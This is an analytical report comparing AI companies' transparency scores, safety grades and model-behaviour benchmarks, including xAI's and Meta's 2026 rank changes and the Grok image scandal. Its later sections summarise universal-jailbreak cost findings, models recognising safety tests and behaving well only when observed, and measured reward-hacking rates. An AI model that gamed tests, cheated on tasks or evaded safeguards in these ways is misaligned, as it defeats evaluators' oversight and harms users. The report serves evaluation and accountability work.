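The third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, scores companies only on disclosure, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

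| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
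| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly because the set of companies changed. Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points on average, while the four new companies averaged 21.5.

Even the smaller fall is partly due to a harder test. Fifty-five of the indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The edition also assesses different models. Mistral's score was for an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

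Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that it trained its model on Microsoft's cloud, but in 2025 it didn't name a provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2.

The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the process. The researchers sent each company its initial score and invited corrections, and by the end the scores had risen by almost 10 points on average. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged about 54, and those whose reports the researchers prepared averaged 25. The gap exists partly because more open companies are more likely to participate. On six indicators that depend on public material, such as open weights or a change log, the first group also scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, but its lead was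 proportionally much smaller. This suggests that answering the researchers' questions raises a score considerably. Other raters who rely on public documents probably also miss things that companies would have told them if asked.

### Disclosure compared with the safety ratings

Five of these companies also appear in all three safety ratings from the last section. The Transparency Index ranks them in the same order as AI Lab Watch: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI. The Transparency Index's rank correlation is 0.8 with the July 2025 AI Safety Index and 0.7 with SaferAI's ratings. So although it measures disclosure, it agrees with the safety ratings at least as well as they agree with each other.

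We would expect this if the safety ratings mostly recorded what companies publish, but also if careful companies tended to be open. For some indicators, a company must do something before it can disclose it. One gives a point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results at release. A company can't honestly earn that point without running the tests, but it could run them and still lose the point by publishing late.

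The Transparency Index has ten indicators on risks and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfy seven, Google three, Meta one and xAI none. Apart from the tie, the five companies rank in the same order on these disclosure indicators as in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, whose reviewers had far more evidence.

Raters also define transparency differently. The Future of Life Institute calls Anthropic's transparency industry-leading because the company publishes its system prompts and model specifications. Yet Anthropic scores only 46 on the Transparency Index, largely because it satisfies just three of the 34 indicators on resources. Anthropic told the index's researchers that the information behind 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Someone worried about biological weapons may not mind that Anthropic keeps its energy use secret, but a researcher who wants to know what went into the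 training data will mind if that information is withheld.

IBM's disclosure score of 95 shows how far disclosure and safety ratings can diverge. IBM doesn't build frontier models, and it put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million. It sells to businesses, which have reason to ask where the training data came from. Its score shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM has not had to control a much more capable model, so the score is little evidence of whether it could.

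IBM satisfies all five indicators on risks, partly by publishing test results for harms such as violent content and discrimination. Wang and colleagues gave IBM no point for reporting safety evaluations, because it had published no results on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Omitting such tests may be reasonable for a weak model, where they matter less. But a frontier developer that made the same disclosures could score 95 without testing for the dangers that most concern safety raters.

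Frontier developers also have more to lose by disclosing enough to earn a high score. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Transparency Index score between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

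## How Meta and xAI changed places in 2026

If safety ratings mostly follow disclosure, a company should rise when it starts answering raters' questions and fall when it stops. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in July, which was also the first time xAI did not answer. Meta had only pointed to published material in 2024, and it answered neither of the 2025 surveys.

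The evidence about the companies' conduct changed too. Meta reported much wider tests of its newest model, while xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a huge scale.

### Where the points moved

In December xAI narrowly held fourth place with a score of 1.17, ahead of Z.ai at 1.12 and Meta at 1.10. By July Meta had risen to 1.32 and xAI had fallen to 0.65, so xAI's lead of 0.07 had become a lead of 0.67 for Meta. About 70% of that swing came from xAI's decline. Meta would have come fourth in July even with its December score, because Z.ai, the next company down, had dropped to 0.88.

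The Institute published exact domain scores in December but only letters in July, so the table gives a range for each change.

| Domain | xAI, December to July | Change in points | Meta, December to July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D (1.18) to D- | −0.48 to −0.18 | D (1.18) to D+ | +0.12 to +0.52 |
| Current harms | F (0.57) to F | −0.57 to +0.13 | D+ (1.33) to D- | −0.63 to −0.33 |
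| Safety frameworks | D+ (1.50) to D | −0.50 to −0.20 | D+ (1.62) to C- | +0.08 to +0.38 |
| Existential safety | F (0.40) to F | −0.40 to +0.30 | F (0.33) to F | −0.33 to +0.37 |
| Governance | D (1.20) to F | −1.20 to −0.50 | D (1.28) to D+ | +0.02 to +0.42 |
| Information sharing | C (2.20) to D | −1.20 to −0.90 | D- (0.85) to D+ | +0.45 to +0.85 |

xAI lost about 3.1 points across the six domains. Information sharing and governance account for between 1.4 and 2.4 of them, or 45% to 77%. Meta's biggest gain was probably in information sharing too. The survey matters most in these two domains. Answering it is itself an indicator of information sharing, and three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, the subject of nearly half the survey's questions.

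The current harms domain relies more on benchmark results and incident records. Meta's grade there fell from D+ to D-, and xAI's stayed at F. Meta therefore overtook xAI even though its grade fell in the domain closest to measuring conduct.

xAI's fourth place in December had itself depended on information sharing. Across the other five domains, Meta was already ahead by an average of 1.15 to 0.97. In that sense the July ranking of the two companies is less of a reversal than it seems.

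### What the survey can explain

Answering the survey is one of ten information-sharing indicators. If reviewers weight all ten equally, it adds at most 0.4 points to the score for that domain and 0.07 to the overall score. Subtracting 0.07 from Meta's overall score and adding it to xAI's would still leave Meta fourth, at 1.25, and xAI seventh, at 0.72.

The content of the answers could matter more. In December xAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 before xAI deployed it widely inside the company. It said some of them had access to a version without safeguards for more than five weeks, but it didn't name them. The survey was the only source for these claims. In July the Institute found nothing about external testing in the system card for Grok 4.1, the later model it assessed.

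The grade fell from D to D-, although the evidence on xAI's risk assessment was otherwise about as good as before. The newer card even describes dangerous-capability tests on versions with the safeguards removed, a detail the Institute had not found for Grok 4.

Something similar may have happened in governance. In December xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but its survey response described one, including who oversees the policy, how investigations stay independent and how the company protects employees from retaliation. In July the Institute credited only four companies with publishing or describing a policy or something close to one, and xAI was not among them. If the policy is still in force, xAI is now like the imaginary company Birch, which applies a measure without saying so publicly.

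The other companies in the lower half of the December ranking offer a rough check on these explanations.

| Company | Answered in December | Answered in July | December score | July score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | No | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Meta | No | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

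Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.30 points on average, although none of them had started or stopped answering the survey. DeepSeek lost slightly more than xAI. Something other than the survey must have lowered these scores, and it may have lowered xAI's too.

Stricter grading is a likely explanation. In December the Institute found no evidence on any of the six risk assessment indicators for DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and both got a D (1.00). In July it again found none, but both got an F, so each lost more than 0.3 points in that domain even though the findings had not changed. Grading may have become stricter because two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, or because reviewers expect more as models become more capable. Stricter grading alone could explain xAI's loss of 0.18 to 0.48 points in risk assessment.

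In information sharing, the same three companies lost between 0.5 and 0.8 points on average, while xAI lost between 0.9 and 1.2. xAI therefore lost 0.1 to 0.7 points more than they did, a range that includes the 0.4 it could have lost for not answering the survey. The rest of its record looks much the same in both editions. xAI had published system prompts but no specification of how its models should behave, and Elon Musk spoke about extreme risks more openly than the company did. Three companies are a small comparison group, but not answering the survey seems to have lowered xAI's score in this domain without explaining most of the fall.

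Meta's gain in information sharing is harder to attribute to the survey. Its score rose by at least 0.45 points while the comparison group's fell, so the survey indicator, worth 0.4 points, can't account for all of the gain. Reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle, but they still described its disclosure record as weak and its stance on safety regulation as adversarial.

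Tegmark told Axios that companies' participation in the survey "shows that they care." But a company can also answer because its communications staff have more time or because it expects to benefit, and it can refuse on legal advice. Such advice would be unsurprising in the case of xAI, which by then faced a lawsuit over its product.

### xAI's framework and the release of Grok 4

xAI's earlier history is a better test of whether new documents raise a score. Its SaferAI score had gone from 0 out of 5, when it had no framework, to 18% after it published a draft in February 2025. The final version, dated 20 August 2025, dropped some of the draft's thresholds and its commitments to external testing. In the later revision of SaferAI's study, xAI scored 16%.

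A two-point fall is too small to mean much by itself, but finishing the document added nothing to the score.

xAI's conduct in the summer of 2025 was quite different from what the 18% might suggest. On 9 July it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a system card. The card followed on 20 August, the same day as the final framework. For six weeks, people were using the model while outsiders had no official account of its dangerous capabilities.

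xAI released the model without a card, though it may have run some of the safety tests by then. The card it published later gave results for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and for deception. But xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, which list public reporting of a model's capabilities and limits among current best practices, and publishing a card at release needs no new science.

The new documents had less effect on the AI Safety Index than on SaferAI's rating. xAI's score fell from 1.23 in July 2025 to 1.17 in December, although it published a final framework and a system card in between and answered the survey both times. This is evidence that the Index doesn't simply reward publication. Reviewers found the documents' content weak, noting in December that xAI's framework contained some numerical thresholds but covered few risks and didn't make clear what the company would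 do if a model crossed one.

That complaint persisted in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found no defined authority for decisions and no body to advise on or audit them, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding." One reviewer also criticised "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including the lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research. The earlier model card for Grok 4 also lacked this data.

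The Institute now advised xAI to build a substantial safety team because it had seen no evidence of a meaningful one. xAI could have provided evidence through the survey's questions about safety practices and teams, but did not.

### The Grok images

In early January 2026, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. The Future of Life Institute cites a Bloomberg report that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day. Researchers estimated that it made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. In March, three teenagers brought a class action alleging that people had used Grok to turn photographs of them into child sexual abuse material.

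xAI first put the responsibility on users. On 4 January it warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 15 January it announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people into clothing such as bikinis. Investigations after that found that the standalone Grok app would still make such images, which users could then post on X.

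A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this well. xAI announced a restriction within eleven days of its first response, so it probably wasn't waiting for a scientific advance. Catching every attempt to bypass a filter may be difficult, but a company can withhold the feature, or switch it off in both products, until the filter works. The episode is better evidence of an adoption gap than an omission from xAI's framework would be, because it doesn't depend on what the company chose to publish.

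The images could do little to lower xAI's score in the Index. Its December score for current harms was already 0.57, so even a fall to zero would have lowered its overall score by just under 0.10. The Institute had also added indicators for major incidents and military use to the domain, which gave reviewers a formal place to weigh the images, but xAI already had the lowest grade they could give.

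xAI's results on most of the benchmarks in that domain had meanwhile improved. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that it ought to refuse, Grok 4 scored 0.40 in December and Grok 4.3 scored 0.77 in July, level with Google DeepMind's model. These are results for text prompts, so they could hardly have detected a problem with image editing. Reviewers kept the grade at F and cited the images, which suggests that the incident outweighed the better test results.

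### Meta's wider testing and fuller framework

Meta's risk assessment grade rose only from D to D+, but the evidence behind it changed a lot. For Llama 4, the model assessed in December, Meta had said that experts designed tests of whether the model could help attackers with certain weapons, but gave no details of the tests' scope or methods. Meta had also used threat-modelling exercises and purpose-built challenges to test whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks or find and exploit security flaws. Meta's report on its newer model, Muse Spark, describes both kinds of test in much more detail and adds tests for loss of control.

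Meta concluded that, without safeguards, Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also named eight outside organisations that had helped, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

A report like this is stronger evidence of what a company does than a promise in a framework. Inventing the results would be risky because outside testers could contradict them, and a company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to report that its model had crossed a danger threshold. But some of the improvement could be in disclosure rather than testing. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 too, and outsiders can't tell how much of that work it left unpublished.

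Meta also did not release Muse Spark's weights. It had released Llama 4's weights without protection against users retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Outsiders can check this change directly, and it removes one way of misusing the model, whether Meta made it for safety or to protect a commercial product.

The case for Meta's framework is weaker. Its grade rose from D+ to C- after Meta published a new version in April 2026, and reviewers praised its account of how harm could occur. But they found the framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks, and criticised it for leaving thresholds undisclosed and giving the board no power over deployment. Meta had also retreated from its pause commitment. In December the Institute had praised the earlier version's clear thresholds, so the grade rose even though reviewers thought some commitments had become vaguer or weaker.

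### Meta's treatment of critics and children

Reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. Meta's governance grade still rose from D to D+. It might have risen further without the enforcement, but the size of the reviewers' deduction can't be determined.

Meta's record on child safety probably did more damage. Court filings unsealed in January 2026 alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had personally approved giving minors access to AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite warnings from his staff. A Meta spokesman said that New Mexico, which is suing the company, had selected documents to give an inaccurate picture.

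A jury then found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. It ordered the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations. The verdict concerned Meta's platforms generally, and Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the trial. The verdict is therefore better evidence about how the company treats known dangers to children than about the safeguards on Muse Spark.

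One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited both the verdict and the companion chatbots when grading current harms. None of the four benchmark collections in this domain had results for Muse Spark, so incidents could count for more in Meta's grade than in its competitors' grades. Meta's fall from D+ to D- in this domain lowered its overall score by 0.06 to 0.11 points. Without it, Meta would have gained around 0.3 points since December instead of 0.22.

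### Dividing the change between documents and conduct

Missing survey answers could explain at most about 0.35 of the 0.52 points xAI lost. This estimate attributes its whole decline in governance (up to 0.20) and risk assessment (up to 0.08) to missing answers, and adds 0.07 for the survey indicator. Without that loss, xAI would have scored 1.00 and come fifth. The true effect is probably much smaller, because companies whose participation hadn't changed also declined in the same domains.

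The images could have lowered xAI's score by up to 0.10 points through the current harms domain. They may also have affected reviewers' grades in other domains, through a rater effect like the one in ESG ratings. For example, a reviewer who had just read about the images might have trusted xAI's governance less. Outsiders can't check for this effect without the individual grades, which would show whether the reviewers who marked xAI down most in one domain also did so in others.

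My best reading of these numbers would be too precise if it gave each cause a percentage.

Judging by the average loss of the three comparison companies, stricter grading could account for roughly half of xAI's fall, but those three companies' losses ranged from 0.11 to 0.55. The rest is small enough that either the missing survey answers or the images could explain much of it.

Meta's rise owes more to what it published. Information sharing added 0.08 to 0.14 points to its overall score, and risk assessment and safety frameworks together added 0.03 to 0.15. The gain in risk assessment probably reflects real work as well as better reporting. Meta's known misconduct lowered its score, but by less than these gains raised it.

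The Institute could separate some of these causes itself. If the July panel regraded the December evidence, comparing the two sets of grades would show how much the standard had changed. If the panel also graded xAI's July record with the December survey answers added back, the result would show how much not answering the July survey had lowered xAI's grade.

Neither exercise would show whether xAI still has outsiders test its models or still protects whistleblowers. Someone would need to see its contracts with testers and how it handles actual complaints. Dated records of the Llama 4 tests would show whether Meta began testing more in 2026 or only began publishing more, and the outside organisations it named could say when their work started.

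## Tests of model behaviour compared with company grades

Outsiders can put the same harmful requests to every company's models and compare the responses, even though they can't read xAI's contracts with its testers. A company can't improve its result on this kind of test by expanding its framework or answering a survey. If the ratings reflect what companies do, the companies with high grades should have the models that are hardest to misuse.

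### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Tests of model behaviour mostly measure refusal, meaning whether a model declines harmful requests. A model that refused everything would get full marks for refusal, so a good test also checks that the model answers harmless questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index of this kind on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers, with more weight given to refusals.

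Suppose a score is a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests and one-third on answering harmless ones. A model that refused 95% of harmful requests but answered only 60% of harmless ones would score 83. One that refused 85% and answered 95% would score 88, so the less strict model would rank higher. Choosing the weights means judging how many useful answers to give up for each dangerous one prevented.

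The index uses five evaluations. Four are adapted from public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). Artificial Analysis built the fifth, which tests whether models still refuse requests when users try common ways of getting round refusals.

All five concern harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the abuse of children. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response, and postponed non-consensual sexual images to a later version. The index would therefore have missed the flaw behind the Grok images. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped draw up the list of risks the index is based on. It would be hard to argue that they tilted the index, because the harms chosen are so uncontroversial.

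Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters those developers run. It tests open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters, because someone who downloads a model to misuse it would not install them. This is a fair way to compare how exposed the public is, but less fair for comparing how carefully two companies trained their models, because only the closed model has filters to back up its training.

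### Resistance to misuse by developer

Developers' own test results are hard to compare because each company picks its tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models had used only 12 by March 2024. They therefore ran the same five benchmarks on every prominent model. One of the five, HarmBench, is a collection of harmful requests. Stanford also runs AIR-Bench, the refusal test on which Grok improved so much in 2026. The Future of Life Institute (2025) used results from both HELM Safety and AIR-Bench in the December 2025 edition of its Index.

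| Company | AI Safety Index score, December 2025 | AIR-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| Meta | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.79 | Not tested |

The two companies with the best grades also have the two best scores on both tests. Among the other companies, grades are a poor predictor of test scores. For example, Alibaba Cloud has the lowest grade but the third-best AIR-Bench score, ahead of Google DeepMind.

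In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a way past the safeguards that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that finding one would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. Finding one cost less than $300 for each of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. For Grok, $58 was enough to cover every subject area tested.

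These sums assume that the attacker uses FAR.AI's tools, so the ratio between them is more informative than the dollar amounts. The sum for the strongest models is at least 240 times the sum for the weakest.

Google DeepMind has a C+ for risk assessment in the July 2026 Index, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its model was much closer to xAI's in how little it took to break its safeguards. The grade and the result are compatible because the risk assessment domain covers how thoroughly a company tests its models. A company could run excellent tests, learn that its safeguards are weak, release the model anyway and keep its C+. But a reader who took the grade as a sign of how well Google's safeguards work would have been badly wrong.

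The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute also concludes that the strength of safeguards can vary hugely with the developer, the type of request and whether the model's weights are open. In its most striking example, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal attack on one leading system as on another released six months earlier. The example concerns biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The report doesn't name the two systems, so the comparison can't be matched with company grades. Some of the difference may also reflect progress over time rather than the choice of developer.

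Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, covers more companies, tracking models from 15 Chinese and Western developers. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives results for the third quarter of 2025. On the safeguard tests, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families scored above 80 on every test.

A Stanford group, an American non-profit and a Beijing organisation all put Anthropic's and OpenAI's models ahead after testing the models' behaviour. Their agreement is better evidence of a real difference than agreement between document-based ratings, which may all reward the same habit of publishing. But the tests cover only one kind of safety measure, and they don't settle how the other companies rank.

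### Correlating Current Harms with the other domains

The July 2026 Index allows a rough check across nine companies, because its Current Harms domain comes close to grading model behaviour. If good model behaviour goes with good company practice, companies with higher grades in this domain should also tend to have higher grades in the others.

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from 1 (a perfect rising line) through 0 (no linear relationship) to −1 (a perfect falling line). The calculation converts letter grades to points, then multiplies each company's difference from the average Current Harms grade by its difference from the average Information Sharing grade. These products add up to 6.11. The squared differences add up to 7.36 for Current Harms and 8.10 for Information Sharing, so the correlation is 6.11 / √(7.36 × 8.10),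 or 0.79. The next table gives the same calculation for other domains, and for the six companies below the top three.

| Correlation of Current Harms with | All nine companies | Six companies below the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Information Sharing | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Governance | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Risk Assessment | 0.60 | −0.33 |

Nine companies are far too few to establish that behaviour goes with openness more than with testing, as the first column might suggest. If they were a random sample from a larger industry, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.95 for openness (measured at 0.79) and from −0.11 to 0.90 for testing (measured at 0.60). The two ranges largely overlap.

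The second column shows where the high figures come from. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have good grades in both domains, while the other six have mostly poor ones. Two such clusters will produce a high correlation even if the grades are unrelated within each cluster. Among the lower six there is almost no relationship, but their Information Sharing grades range only from D- to D+, so the low figure is weak evidence too.

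The domains also share graders, so a grader's overall view of a company could make its grades agree across domains, a rater effect seen in ESG ratings. Only four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are benchmark results. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic for its military work, and xAI's and Meta's grades depended heavily on incidents.

Using AIR-Bench directly avoids most of these problems, since no reviewer can influence it. Across the eight companies in the table above, AIR-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the overall grades of December 2025. Without the top three companies, the correlation is −0.60. This negative figure means little, because the five remaining grades differ by less than 0.2 points, but it gives no sign that a slightly better grade means a slightly better-behaved model.

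The top three also have more money than most of the others. A rich company can hire some people to train its models carefully and others to write long system cards, so the correlation would appear even if neither activity affected the other.

### Four companies that publish little

Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for risk assessment in July 2026, but their grades for current harms ranged from a C- for Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to a D- for DeepSeek and an F for Mistral. Knowing that a company has published almost nothing about testing for dangerous capabilities is therefore little help in predicting how its models will behave.

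Alibaba's grade was higher for current harms (C-) than for risk assessment (F) partly because the evidence came from different sources. Companies have to supply the evidence for risk assessment themselves, and reviewers gave no credit where a company disclosed nothing. For current harms, other people had run tests, so Alibaba's lack of disclosure lowered its grade less. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark performance stronger than they expected.

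Even this outside evidence is incomplete. HELM Safety had no result for the flagship models of Z.ai and Alibaba, and the Future of Life Institute recorded them as not evaluated in December 2025. The AIR-Bench scores for both companies come from other models in the same families. The reviewers had to decide how far a score for one Qwen model applies to another, and they may well have reached different conclusions.

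China's laws further complicate the grading. In its December edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that domestic rules give Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability on some indicators. For example, China has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025, which bears directly on the watermarking indicator. By July, the reviewers were using the law both for and against the companies. They thought the ratings of all three Chinese developers largely reflected regulation rather than leadership on safety, and one reviewer called full deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced systems.

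Measures that a company adopts because the law requires them should count fully in a rating of whether known measures are in use, but much less in a prediction of how the company will handle a danger that no law covers. The Index gives one grade for both purposes.

The law alone doesn't seem to explain how these models behave. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek operate under the same rules but scored 0.79, 0.55 and 0.48 on AIR-Bench, which put Alibaba above Google DeepMind and DeepSeek near the bottom. DeepSeek's model was older than Alibaba's, which may account for some of the gap between them.

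Mistral published little, but the reviewers also told it to improve its weak benchmark results, so its F for current harms was based on more than a lack of disclosure.

A test of open models, which Mistral complains the Index penalises, suggests that openness is only part of the problem. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a ranking published on 3 December by Arena, a company that began as a Berkeley research project. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models that could act on a computer cut off from the internet. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines; 8.4% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot; and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from China's MiniMax.

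All 15 models have open weights, so openness can't explain a twelvefold difference between them. Nationality can't either, since Chinese models are near both ends of the range. Promises don't seem to make much difference. Of these three developers, only MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, and it never published the framework it had promised. Open models do seem to behave worse than closed ones as a group, and Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that they fared worst in another recent comparison. But a developer of open models still has a lot of room to improve their behaviour without closing them.

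An average can also hide where a model is weak. M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five runs. If every run had an independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the figure would have been about 95%. The model therefore refused some requests reliably and complied with others repeatedly. Arena's models as a group complied more often with requests about fraud (18.9%) than about cyberattacks (11.6%).

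### Whether the benchmarks measure safety

Ren, Basart and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, that many safety benchmarks may really measure how capable a model is. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, did this for dozens of models, and checked how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, so a developer could report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. Truthfulness tests are a likely example, since a model that knows more will give fewer false answers.

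This would be a serious problem here because the companies with the highest grades also tend to have the strongest models. But refusal seems less affected by it than most other things a test could measure. Grok 4 was among the most capable models of 2025 and came last on AIR-Bench. Inkling 2 Small came first in Arena's test, and its name suggests it is not a large model. Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores against its measure of intelligence, so readers can check the relationship for each new set of models.

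Some benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between companies. On the four HELM Safety tests other than HarmBench, the six companies with results all scored between 0.92 and 1.00 in late 2025. HarmBench accounts for more than three-quarters of the gap between the best overall score (OpenAI's 0.98) and the worst (xAI's 0.84). XSTest, one of the other four, mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* lists it as saturated, meaning that models have nearly reached the top of the scale.

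A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries, warns that models have learned to tell safety evaluations from real use, according to Fattahi's (2026) summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, notes in *AISN #66* that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Opus 4.5 found such a tendency.

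Whether a model recognises a test probably matters less when the test measures refusal than when it measures other behaviour. A real request for help with a weapon looks much like a test of whether the model will help, so a model that refuses whenever it suspects a test will also refuse most criminals. Recognition is a bigger problem in tests of what a model does when it thinks nobody is checking. A model that behaves well only under observation would get an undeserved perfect score if it recognised such a test.

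MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate benchmark, warns that its tests have only negative predictive power, meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one shows only that the testers didn't find a critical weakness. The same applies to FAR.AI's results. Its cheap attacks on Gemini and Grok prove that those models' safeguards could fail, but its results for Claude and GPT prove only that they withstood the attacks it tried, and it held some attacks back.

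A failed test also does not prove that anyone could have used the model to do harm. The UK AI Security Institute points out that when a model complies with a dangerous request, the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. A weak model that answers everything could be less dangerous than a strong one that answers one request in a hundred. Allowing for capability therefore favours companies such as Mistral, if their models really are less capable, and counts against xAI and Google.

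### Refusal and loss of control

Refusal tests check how a model responds to a person who wants to do harm. Loss of control is a different danger, in which a model does something neither its developer nor its user wanted while carrying out an ordinary task. A model could refuse every request for a weapon and still cheat, lie about its work or evade restrictions without being asked.

A model's actions can also differ from what it writes. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model took an action before refusing. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would have counted those cases as safe.

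Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them, measures misuse and loss of control separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For misuse, it reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, and for loss of control, the share of runs in which a model cheated on an ordinary task (reward hacking). Lower figures are better.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
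|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

OpenAI's models do better than Google's on all three measures, but by very different margins. The rate for OpenAI's Astra is about half that of Google's Neon for biological misuse and a tenth for cheating. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, came out six days before Neon and cheated in 18.6% of runs. The two Google models therefore differ more in cheating rate than Neon and Astra do, and no company-wide grade can show that.

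Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which creates a possible conflict of interest when Gray Swan's tests rank OpenAI's models ahead of others. FAR.AI and Concordia AI also found OpenAI's models ahead, at least on misuse.

Refusal and loss-of-control safety have not improved together in Concordia AI's monitoring, which suggests that refusal is not a good guide to loss of control. According to the heading of its report for the first quarter of 2026, listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved while loss-of-control safety stagnated. In late 2025, only four of the models it tracked scored above 80 on MASK, an honesty test that Concordia AI treats as an early warning of loss of control, and 30% scored below 50.

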